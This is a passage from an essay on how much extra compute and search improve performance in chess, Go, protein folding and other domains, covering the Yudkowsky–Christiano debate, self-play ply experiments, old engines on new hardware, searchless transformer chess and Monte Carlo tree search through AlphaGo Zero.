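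Protein folding shows how large the difference can be. The researchers searched about 200 publications but found usable figures on compute for only five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, and they had to estimate AlphaFold's compute from that of a similar program. With five data points, the 95% range for the gain from a tenfold increase in compute runs from about 2 to 11 points. As a check, the researchers used experiments by Rosetta@home, which runs a protein-folding program on volunteers' computers. Those experiments kept the program the same but had it calculate more candidate structures for each protein.

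The paper describes the resulting gains as 3% to 8% for ten times the compute, with the smallest on the hardest proteins, the kind the main analysis covers. But its regression results list gains of only 0.003 to 0.008 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. On the hardest proteins, then, ten times the compute seems to have added about 0.3 points with the program held fixed, compared with 6.7 points across the five different systems. Even if the 3% figure means a gain of 3 points, that is less than half as large. Most of the difference between AlphaFold 2 and its predecessors probably came from a design that could use the extra compute.

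The oil result is even harder to interpret. It covers only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and the researchers distrusted Chevron's figures, which often jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next. They estimate that each tenfold increase in compute raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, but that the success rate with a given amount of compute fell by 14 points a year as the easier sites ran out. BP's compute grew by about 70% a year, enough to add about 10 points. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that BP's success rate fell by about 4 points a year, or more than 80 points over two decades. It seems more likely that the regression did not reliably separate the effect of growing compute from the effect of sites getting harder, since both trends ran over the same years.

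The data don't determine the exact shape of the curve either. The same researchers also fitted power laws, in which ten times the compute multiplies performance by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. The two fits are only roughly comparable because one predicts performance and the other its logarithm. The power law accounts for 80% of the variation in chess, against 88% for the log-linear curve. The corresponding figures are 63% and 49% for Go, and 92% and 94% for three-day forecasts. Both curves have steeply diminishing returns.

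All five domains already used a lot of compute when the researchers chose them. The researchers suggest that the pattern is broader because much of science and engineering also needs finer approximations or deeper searches, and they cite the research firm Hyperion's collection of 690 examples of high-performance computing. But organisations buy supercomputers when they have reason to think that supercomputers will help, so a list of supercomputer projects would include few tasks on which extra compute makes no difference. The five cases show that other tasks, including some outside games, benefit from extra compute as chess does, but they don't show how common such tasks are.

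### Yudkowsky's case against a single growth rule

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky accepts that chess ratings seem to rise log-linearly with compute, but denies that we can infer from this what to expect elsewhere. He lists the chess result first among the evidence bearing on the view that returns are logarithmic, but other items on the list point the other way. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and, in his judgement, get much more than four times the practical benefit from it, though he warns against concluding that brain size alone explains the difference. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to make the previous comparable step. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but its chips also improved exponentially, and at a faster rate.

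Since all these facts are true together, Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "Grand Growth Rule" for the returns on thinking. He also rejects counting how many historical cases had each kind of curve and treating AI as another random draw. Most of the processes he lists behaved quite regularly, which suggests that each curve depended on how that process worked. For chess, he proposes a model in which the strength of programs depends on computing resources and the total time engineers have spent improving the algorithms. The estimates for protein folding show why he would want both, because a model with only compute would badly overestimate what Rosetta@home could gain by recruiting more volunteers.

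The differences among his cases may come partly from the units. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. In the chess record, each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant number of points to the rating, which is the same as multiplying those odds by a constant factor. Comparing the rating with Intel's transistor count therefore doesn't show that chess has worse returns than chip-making. A fair comparison would require knowing which measure of chess ability corresponds to what people care about in the other field, which can't be determined from the curves alone.

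Yudkowsky gives a further reason not to extend a trend beyond the conditions that produced it. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at the same rate even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. The historical trend came from human engineers who thought at a constant speed. If the engineers ran on computers, a naive calculation would have computing power double in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe those figures, but he expects faster engineers to make faster progress. The chess record has the same limitation, because people wrote the programs and chess engines did not design the chips they ran on.

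### Steady investment as a rival explanation

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave an explanation for why progress is often smooth that does not depend on search. He argued that when many people work on a problem and care about the result, they find the easy improvements quickly, and each later improvement is small compared with what already exists. Big jumps come mainly in areas that have had little attention. He thought Go programs could improve so quickly because people had previously invested extremely little in them. On this account, chess progressed steadily because many programmers worked on it for decades, and AI in general should progress more steadily as more money goes into it.

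The cost records that Thompson and colleagues compiled partly fit the theory that smooth progress comes from steady investment. Spending on Go hardware was uneven. It rose sharply in 2008, when MoGo's developers borrowed supercomputers, and reached a new peak in 2016 with AlphaGo. In chess, hardware spending peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, but ratings kept rising. If steady progress required steady spending on machines, chess should have slowed down. Christiano could reply that programmers' attention matters more than the hardware budget, and that cheaper chips made up for smaller budgets. That is reasonable, but it makes investment harder to measure, and the theory needs a measure of investment that doesn't depend on how smooth progress was.

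The theory also depends on how broadly one defines a field. AlphaGo's jump looks like the result of neglect if the field is Go programming, since few people were working on Go programs before it. But many people were working on neural networks, and Yudkowsky argued in the debate that AlphaGo contained only a small amount of new technology compared with earlier AI systems. If the relevant field was machine learning as a whole, then a well-funded field making gradual technical progress still produced a sudden gain in one skill. One board game doesn't refute Christiano's forecast, which concerns abilities valuable enough to attract heavy investment of their own, but it does mean that steady investment in AI as a whole need not produce steady progress in every ability.

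## How much of chess strength comes from search

McCarthy and Sutton disagreed about whether chess programmers had taken the right approach, but both assumed that chess programs owed their strength mainly to examining more positions on faster machines. Programmers have tested how far that is true by letting a program search one ply deeper, running old programs on new computers, and making a program choose its move without searching.

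### What one more ply is worth

The derivation of the straight line on the chess chart depends on the assumption that each extra ply adds about the same number of rating points. Tournament records can't confirm this, because later programs had better evaluation functions as well as deeper search. Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the five-domain study), who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, isolated the effect of depth by having two copies of Belle play each other. The copies were identical except that one searched a ply deeper.

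Thompson's first matches between copies of Belle, published in 1982, covered search depths from three to eight plies, with 20 games for each pair of neighbouring depths. The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, which scored 5½ against the five-ply copy. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the experiments of this kind published up to then and gives Belle's average gain as 246 Elo per ply. In a second experiment, by Condon and Thompson, every version from four to nine plies played every other, for 300 games in all, and the average gain was 217 Elo per ply.

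They assumed that each extra ply multiplied Belle's work by about 5.5, which is close to what ideal alpha-beta pruning allows. On that assumption, ten times the compute added about 290 to 330 points, more than the 242 in the five-domain regression. Other programmers got similar results. An extra ply added 228 points for the program Phoenix, about 200 for The Turk and 195 for Hitech. Hitech's team also tested Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, which gained 232. The larger gain would fit the idea that deeper search partly makes up for a poor evaluation, but each pair of versions played only 16 games, so the difference could easily be chance.

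*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reported that a program typically scored about 80% against a copy searching one ply less, and that this advantage did not seem to change with depth. In Othello and checkers, the gain from each extra ply shrank as depth increased. On this evidence, chess was unusual even among board games with perfect information and exact rules. But the researchers believed that returns diminished in chess too, and that the programs' frequent mistakes and the unusual length of their games hid the effect.

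Heinz thought the matches had been too short to tell. If the deeper copy would score 75% in the long run, its score in a 20-game match would fall between about 56% and 94% in 95% of cases, which corresponds to a lead of between about 40 and 480 Elo. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and he played 14,650 in all with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. The last column below gives the deeper copy's share of the games that were not drawn.

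| Plies searched | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Gain in Elo | Share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 | 80% |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 | 80% |
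| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 | 79% |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 | 75% |

The value of a ply fell by half, from 169 points to 84. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that a ply was worth less at the deep end of this range than at the shallow end, but he could not determine exactly how fast its value fell. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz's analysis had suggested. The deeper copy won every match comfortably, so there was no sign of the pathology that Nau described.

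Draws account for much of the decline. The deeper copy lost about as often at twelve plies as at six, but it won less often and drew more. It won close to 80% of decisive games in every match until the last, which had only 500 decisive games, too few to be sure that the final drop is real. Because a draw gives each side half a point, more draws bring the two copies closer in rating even if the better one still wins four decisive games in five. The returns still diminish, since a program that draws games it used to win is gaining less from its extra ply. But the decline is partly due to chess itself, where careful players often draw, and a game without draws might show a slower decline.

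Programmers also measured the effect of deeper search without playing games. They had a program search the same positions to increasing depths and counted how often another ply changed its choice of move. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn found in 1997 that the program Crafty still switched moves in about 15% to 17% of positions at each ply from nine to fourteen, and Heinz got a steady 15% or so with his own program down to sixteen. When Crafty searched to 20 plies in a 2005 experiment, new best moves became rarer, especially towards the end of the game. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the decline depended on how good the position was for the player and on the quality of the evaluation function. A new move may be only slightly better than the old one, so rating gains can shrink even if the rate of changes stays steady.

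Matches between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate each gain. Stockfish 13 was 379 points above Stockfish 3 on a rating list of many different engines, but 631 points above it in matches between Stockfish versions. A deeper copy probably finds nearly everything the shallower one finds and a little more, whereas an unrelated opponent may have strengths that an extra ply does not overcome. Exaggeration on this scale would more than explain why Belle gained 217 to 246 points per ply when the regression implied about 187. It would explain why the gains fell with depth only if the exaggeration also shrank with depth.

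### Why a bending curve can leave a straight record

Modern engines prune so selectively that search depth no longer means much, so testers now limit the number of positions an engine may examine. The results below are from one such test, in which Houdini 3, a leading engine of its day, played a copy of itself that could examine twice as many positions.

| Positions examined per move | Gain from doubling them |
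|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 Elo |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 Elo |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 Elo |
| about 1 million to 2 million | 93 Elo |
| about 2 million to 4 million | 79 Elo |

A similar 2021 test of Stockfish 8 found that doubling compute added about 300 points when compute was very low, about 70 in the range where engines usually play, and about 30 beyond that. At the highest setting, a doubling added only 14 points, but the match's 100 games were too few to reliably distinguish a gain of 14 from one of 30.

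Any one engine therefore gains strength quickly from the first doublings of compute and more slowly from later ones. The regression's 242 points per tenfold increase in compute equal about 73 per doubling, which happens to match the middle of the Stockfish curve. Yet the record since 1957, which covers an enormous range of compute, looks roughly log-linear.

The likeliest reason is that programmers kept changing the programs. In November 2025 John Kominek posted results for five versions of Stockfish in *The future of computer chess*, a discussion among Thorsten Czub and other users of the forum TalkChess. At the steepest part of its curve, the oldest version gained 100 points from a doubling. Stockfish 5 gained 150, Stockfish 11 gained 229 and Stockfish 16 gained 319. Each new version got more out of its first few thousand positions, and by the time the old program's curve was flattening,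 players had moved to a new program with a higher curve. (Kominek fixed the number of positions per move, which ignores how well an engine manages its clock, and the work per position changed by a factor of about two between versions.)

If this is right, the critics' derivation explains why deeper search helps but not why progress followed a straight line. Progress would have flattened out if programs had only searched deeper. The straight line also required better programs, which the rules of chess don't guarantee.

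Kominek's curves also appear to be approaching a ceiling near 4000. He attributes this to the length of the game. Once two engines average about one mistake per thousand moves, most of their games contain no mistake that matters and end in draws. If a game lasted a million moves, there would be room for further classes of stronger players. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, also puts the limit at around 4000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026). He argues that chess is a draw with good play, but he doesn't calculate the figure.

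The rating ceiling depends on how testers choose the opening positions. Kominek thinks that 4500 may be reasonable if they pick openings that favour one side, and that balanced openings put it below 4000. So the smallest gains in these experiments are partly due to chess offering few chances to beat a nearly perfect opponent. There is no reason to expect gains to flatten in the same way in a task where a better answer is always possible and always counts for more.

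### Old programs on new computers

In 2021 Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 to anyone who could separate the contribution of better chess software from that of faster hardware. He asked how much less compute a new engine needs to match an old one, and how much more compute the old engine needs to match the new one. He expected the second number to be larger, because programmers design engines for the machines of their time, and an old engine may make poor use of extra compute.

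A tester compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with roughly a thirtieth of the compute, although the second estimate rests on ten games. Christiano's two numbers are therefore about the same for this pair.

Good home computers became about eight times faster between 2013 and 2021. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap on the rating list and 30% of the 631-point gap in matches between versions. The tester concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress and better algorithms explained the rest.

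The upper figure is probably too high. If both gaps compare the two versions on equivalent hardware, as such tests aim to do, they measure only the software gain, and the gain from the faster computer must be added. Using the rating list, total progress would be 568 points, with 379 from software and 189, or a third, from hardware. Hardware's share is similar when counted in doublings, since it supplied three and the software was worth another five.

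For a longer comparison, the same tester used Rebel 6, a descendant of the program that won the 1992 world computer championship in Madrid. Rebel 6 was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a modern server, with about 200 times the compute, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. That result puts it about 941 points behind Stockfish, at roughly 2689. Stockfish on the modern machine is 1,215 points stronger than Rebel on the Pentium, and new hardware alone closed 274 points of that gap, or 23%.

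But that percentage depends on moving the old program to the new machine first. Moving the new program to the old machine first gives a different split. The tester had earlier estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level, around 2860, on a 100 MHz 486, a 1994 home computer somewhat slower than the Pentium. By that estimate, software contributes about 450 points, or perhaps 550 on the Pentium, and hardware contributes more than half of the total. These figures are rough because they mix program versions and rating lists. The two orders give different splits because Stockfish makes much better use of a fast computer than Rebel does, and there is no neutral way to divide the credit for the combination.

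The 88% in the five-domain regression measures how closely ratings followed compute while hardware and software were both improving, whereas experiments with old programs keep the software fixed. In those experiments, ten times the compute added about 120 points to Rebel's rating and about 210 to Stockfish 3's, compared with 242 in the regression, so better programs probably account for some of the 242. The regression also goes back to 1957, when machines examined so few positions that extra compute raised ratings far more than it does now. A test that starts in the 1990s leaves out that period.

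Chess software often improves by judging positions better, without any new way of searching. The 2008 jump on the Swedish list came with Rybka 3, and *The New Chess World Champion* attributes that version's improvement partly to Larry Kaufman, who tuned its evaluation function by testing changes in play.

Users of TalkChess have argued about how much credit programmers deserve for progress in computer chess. In *The future of computer chess*, Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, pointed to a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a Stockfish from April 2020. Both ran on one core of a 2020 computer, and Stockfish won easily even though Fruit had a thousand times as much time. Christopher Whittington objected that much of the progress in software was possible only because programmers had more memory and speed. De Man replied that the 2020 Stockfish would run well on a 2005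 computer, so memory could not explain the result. He agreed that hardware had helped in another way, by letting programmers test each small change in huge numbers of fast games.

The Stockfish team develops its program for laptops and phones on what Kominek calls effectively a supercomputer cluster. He thinks that hardware and software drive each other's progress and that nobody can fully separate them. The swapping experiments count all the compute used in development as part of the software. They show that examining more positions during the game accounts for perhaps a quarter to a half of recent progress. Compute's total contribution must be larger, but the experiments don't measure it.

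### Choosing a move without searching

AlphaZero changed where chess programs use their compute. For each position, its neural network estimates the probability that each possible move is the right one (the policy output) and the result of the game (the value output). AlphaZero uses both to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the game tree selectively. The search repeatedly follows promising moves from the current position to one it has not yet examined, has the network evaluate that position, and uses the score to decide which moves to explore further. In 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

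Stockfish's developers responded by improving the evaluation and keeping the fast search. Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which Yu Nasu had introduced for shogi. A move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only the affected part of the network and reuses the rest. The developers trained the network on position scores from an earlier version of Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation. In Kominek's tests, the largest gain from doubling the number of positions searched rose from 229 points in Stockfish 11, the last major version before NNUE, to 319 in Stockfish 16. Other parts of the program also changed, but the comparison provides no evidence that a better evaluation makes search less useful.

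Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) went further and removed search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to judge chess moves. They took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion labelled examples. To choose a move, the trained network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction without considering the opponent's replies.

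The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only about 1.3% of which started from a position in that data.

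The same network, however, had a rating of only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People usually resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Finally, a chess master who looked at the games noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do. The last explanation matters most here because a short search would catch that kind of mistake.

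The program had trouble finishing won games too. When several moves looked certain to win, it might switch plans from one turn to the next and make no progress. The researchers added a rule that if the network and Stockfish both gave the network's top five moves a winning chance above 99%, the program would play Stockfish's choice among them. So it did use a searching engine in some positions, but only when it was already winning by a wide margin.

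A more basic criticism is that the network learned to predict the results of searches. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds to produce each training label, which adds up to about 24 years of computing on a single processor. The word "amortized" in the title refers to doing these searches in advance. The network was still weaker than Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, which had a tournament rating of 2711, 412 points higher. With that gap, the network would be expected to score about 9% against it.

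The network may still look ahead without an explicit search. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and Ruoss and colleagues point out that successive layers might learn to carry out successive steps of something like a search. When they varied the number of layers but kept the size of the network fixed, networks with two or four layers solved about half the puzzles or fewer, and one with eight solved 79.5%. A network with 16 layers solved only slightly more, 81.3%, and one with 32 did no better than the one with eight. This fits the idea that some of the calculation has to happen in sequence, but it doesn't show what the layers are calculating.

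Later networks depend less on Stockfish. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built one for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. They changed how the network represents relations between squares, because a bishop's most important square may be at the far end of a diagonal. The network reached 2347 on the DeepMind scale by playing the move its policy output ranked highest. This was slightly above DeepMind's 2299 and took about a thirtieth of the arithmetic per move. It also learned from search, because its training data came from games Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions for each move.

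In 2026, Leela's networks were still the usual example of strong play without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one called BT4 and describes its policy output alone as grandmaster level. One piece of evidence is that it won all five games against a player rated above 2100. This is weak evidence, because a player only 200 points stronger than that opponent would win all five about a quarter of the time if no games were drawn. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows DeepMind's approach more closely. Its network learned from Stockfish 17 and has to find moves in any arrangement of pieces, including those unlike ordinary games.

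### What search still adds

The clearest evidence comes from giving the same network different amounts of search. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament that also included their own networks. The middle column gives the ratings when the program compares the positions after each of its legal moves, which Monroe and Chalmers count as a search one ply deep.

| Network | First choice of the policy output | Best position after one move | 400 steps of tree search |
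|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Tree search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo points over playing its network's first-choice move, and Leela's by 566, a lead that gives an expected score of about 96%. Without search, Leela was still about 500 points stronger than AlphaZero, so a better network can add nearly as much strength as 400 steps of search. Ruoss and colleagues warn that training methods and inputs differ between the engines, but each row of the table compares a single engine with and without search.

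Looking a single ply ahead seems to help less as networks improve. It added 215 points to AlphaZero's network, 126 to Leela's and only 38 to the one that Monroe and Chalmers built, while requiring around 20 times as much arithmetic. The last figure comes from separate matches, so it is only loosely comparable. A network that already ranks moves well presumably makes few mistakes that looking one ply ahead can correct. Hundreds of steps of search can find much longer tactics, and this added another 440 points for Leela on top of the gain from one ply.

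In a smaller experiment, developers with two machines kept a chess network fixed and varied only the search. Tree search with 800 steps added 286 points, and each further doubling of the steps added about 55, with no sign of levelling off at 12,800. Making the network up to twice as large had no measurable effect, while eight times as much training data added about 90 points. At that scale, search was clearly the best use of extra compute. DeepMind had far more data, and its transformer did benefit from being larger. Making it 15 times larger added 234 points, and doubling its size again added about 40 more.

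Even an immense search does not help in some positions. In one game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but managed to build a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated itself as overwhelmingly winning. Its evaluation stayed that way for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, without searching, judged the position a probable draw and gave the one saving move a probability of 93%. A fortress is hard for a search because nothing decisive happens within any depth it can reach, so it keeps returning the same mistaken evaluation.

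The strongest engines combine a trained network with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the Computer Chess Rating Lists had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on 19 April 2026. But some networks can play very good chess without searching during the game, which weakens the claim that chess is simply a test of looking ahead. These networks are less useful as a model for tasks without exact rules. Stockfish needed an exact simulator to produce DeepMind's labels, and Leela needed one to search 600 positions for every move in its training games. Someone training a network to run a company or treat a patient would have no comparable way to produce billions of reliable examples.

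## Go and Hex, where counting pieces does not score a position

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Programmers have always been able to simulate Go exactly, as they can chess, yet for decades Go programs were much weaker than chess programs. Programmers lacked a quick way to estimate who was ahead before the game ended.

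Counting pieces, as chess programs do, is little help in Go because each player adds one stone per turn, so the totals stay nearly level until somebody makes a large capture. A group that looks solid may also already be impossible to save. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, describe counts of material and available moves as "next to worthless" in Go and say that a move's effect may only become clear 50 or 100 moves later.

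### Why chess-style search gained little

Go also has a wider game tree. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of legal moves at around 200, compared with 35 in the middle of a chess game. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 14 in Go and 5.9 in chess, so ten times the compute adds about 0.87 of a ply in Go, roughly a third less than the 1.3 it adds in chess. The lack of an evaluation function is a worse problem, because a program that has searched six plies must still evaluate positions that may be 200 moves from the end.

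Programmers tried to fill the gap with human knowledge. Traditional programs relied on thousands of patterns entered by hand, sometimes over many person-years. The Many Faces of Go ran small alpha-beta searches to decide whether each group of stones would survive, then used the results to score the whole board. This resembles the division of the board that McCarthy thought Go required. According to Gelly and Silver, thirty years of such attempts produced an understanding of positions no better than a weak amateur's.

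### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The alternative was to play the game out from the position being judged, using random moves for both sides, until the game ended and the rules gave a result. The program repeated this many times and averaged the results. Programmers had tried this in the 1990s, and Bouzy and Helmstetter found in 2003 that it produced reasonable moves without an evaluation function. In 2006 programmers combined it with a growing game tree to make Monte Carlo tree search. Sylvain Gelly's MoGo and Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone were two of the first programs to use it.

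The search repeats four steps:

1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree, favouring those that have done well and those it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. It plays random or lightly guided moves from there to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move it followed through the tree.

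A common version called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) chooses the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those games it won, N is the number of times it has passed through the position, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose c is 0.5 and the program has tried move A 80 times, winning 48, and move B 20 times, winning 10. A's value is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B's is 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the program tries B next even though A has the better record. If B loses, its value falls to 0.71 and the program returns to A. It chooses the opponent's moves in the same way, but from the opponent's point of view. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

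Random games can provide evidence about a game between good players because a player with a large, secure territory will usually keep it even when both sides play badly, and averaging thousands of results reveals that advantage. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) point out in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that anyone can build such an estimate for any game with explicit rules. An exact simulator can therefore make up for the lack of a fast evaluation function, though it takes more compute.

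With this method and two refinements, MoGo became the first program to reach master level on a 9×9 board and the first to beat a professional. By 2009, the best programs also held low master ranks on the full board, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Bourki and colleagues measured the effect of extra compute by having MoGo play a copy of itself that simulated twice as many games per move. The Elo figures below are calculated from their results using the usual formula.

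| Simulated games per move | Doubled copy's wins, 19×19 | Gain, 19×19 | Doubled copy's wins, 9×9 | Gain, 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 90.5% | 392 Elo | 71.1% | 156 Elo |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 84.5% | 295 Elo | 68.7% | 137 Elo |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 80.2% | 243 Elo | 66.5% | 119 Elo |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 58.5% | 60 Elo | 61.0% | 78 Elo |

As with the chess engines, the first doublings help a lot and later ones help much less. The real gains are probably even smaller, because matches between copies of the same program exaggerate improvement in Go too.

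In some positions, more simulation made MoGo worse. Bourki and colleagues set up a capturing race, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, and gave MoGo such a large lead that it should have played elsewhere. MoGo played elsewhere every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. They then added a program that solved the race correctly, and made MoGo discard simulations that contradicted the solution. With 30,000 simulations, this version never found a good move. Even a beginner can understand the position, so MoGo's weakness here was not a lack of computing power.

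### Search traps and the difference between the two games

Monte Carlo tree search soon dominated computer Go but did badly in chess. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) attribute this to "search traps". A player falls into a trap of level k by making a move that lets the opponent force a win within k plies. In the 200 grandmaster games they checked, about 12% of positions after 47 plies contained a trap of level 5 or less.

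Averaging the results of simulated games can hide a trap. Suppose Black has 30 replies to a move by White, and 29 of them lose while the other wins by force. Minimax scores White's move as a loss, but a simple average over the replies gives White a 97% win rate. Monte Carlo tree search will concentrate on Black's winning reply if that reply keeps winning in simulated games. But if Black must follow it with several more exact moves, the simulated games will seldom reach the win.

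Ramanujan and colleagues tested this using scores from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In a position with a level-5 trap, UCT scored the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, which is almost the same. When the search started in the trapped position, UCT detected level-3 traps, but at level 5 its score stayed above −0.15 even after it had examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the forced win. Nearly 70% of its search effort went to positions deeper than the trap.

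The quality of the evaluation function doesn't fully explain the difference. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) describes a test in which UCT used GNU Chess's evaluation function instead of random games. Even after 50,000 rounds of search, UCT was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same function. But when both programs had no chess knowledge and minimax scored each unfinished position with one random game, UCT scored between 74% and 96% against it. Minimax therefore needed a good evaluation function to win at chess, but giving UCT the same function was not enough to close the gap.

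They argue that traps are rare in Go because players build up territory across the whole board, while a chess game can end suddenly with the loss of a king. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. MoGo's trouble with capturing races suggests that Go also has short tactical sequences that averaging handles badly. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* reports that both methods play Mancala well, so games don't divide neatly between the two.

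Go also rewarded search once programmers had found a suitable method, which faster hardware alone did not provide. The claim that chess rewards search and other games do not is therefore too simple.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo used training compute to produce the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand. DeepMind trained one neural network to propose moves, first on games between strong human players and then through self-play. It trained another to predict the winner. During a game, Monte Carlo tree search used the first network to choose which moves to explore and combined the second network's predictions with the results of simulated games. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

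In 2017, AlphaGo Zero combined the two networks into one and learned without human games. Its search usually found better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search. The improved network then made the search stronger, which produced better training examples. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that the search also helps by suggesting an improvement at every move, so training doesn't depend on working out from the final result which moves were good.

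*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated the versions of AlphaGo on a common scale. The TPUs in the table are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Program | Elo rating | Main processors used during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3739 | 48 TPUs |
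| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3055 | |

Go programs with a learned evaluation still benefited from search, as the chess networks did. Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's network, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a chess network rated 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes a rebuilt version of DeepMind's Go program and reports that doubling the search still added about 200 points to the final model. MoGo gained only 60 from its largest measured doubling, though the two programs started from different amounts of search.

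But AlphaGo Zero also beat its predecessor by more than 1,400 points while using a twelfth as many TPUs during play, so greater run-time compute can't explain the improvement. Without search, its network was almost as strong as the full program that beat Fan Hui. The improvement came from training, and Amodei and Hernandez estimated in *AI and Compute* (2018) that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network from 2012.

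*Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) describes a later 9×9 tournament in which Pachi and KataGo each ran 500 simulations per move. Pachi, which uses traditional simulated games, reached about 1660 on the European rating scale, while KataGo, which uses a trained network, reached about 3200. The comparison favours KataGo because each of its simulations involves much more arithmetic, but it still shows that a bigger search wasn't the only way to improve at Go.

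Better methods soon made training cheaper as well. Jang says that KataGo needed about a fortieth of the training compute in 2020, and that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what cost DeepMind millions.

### How far ahead of the trend?

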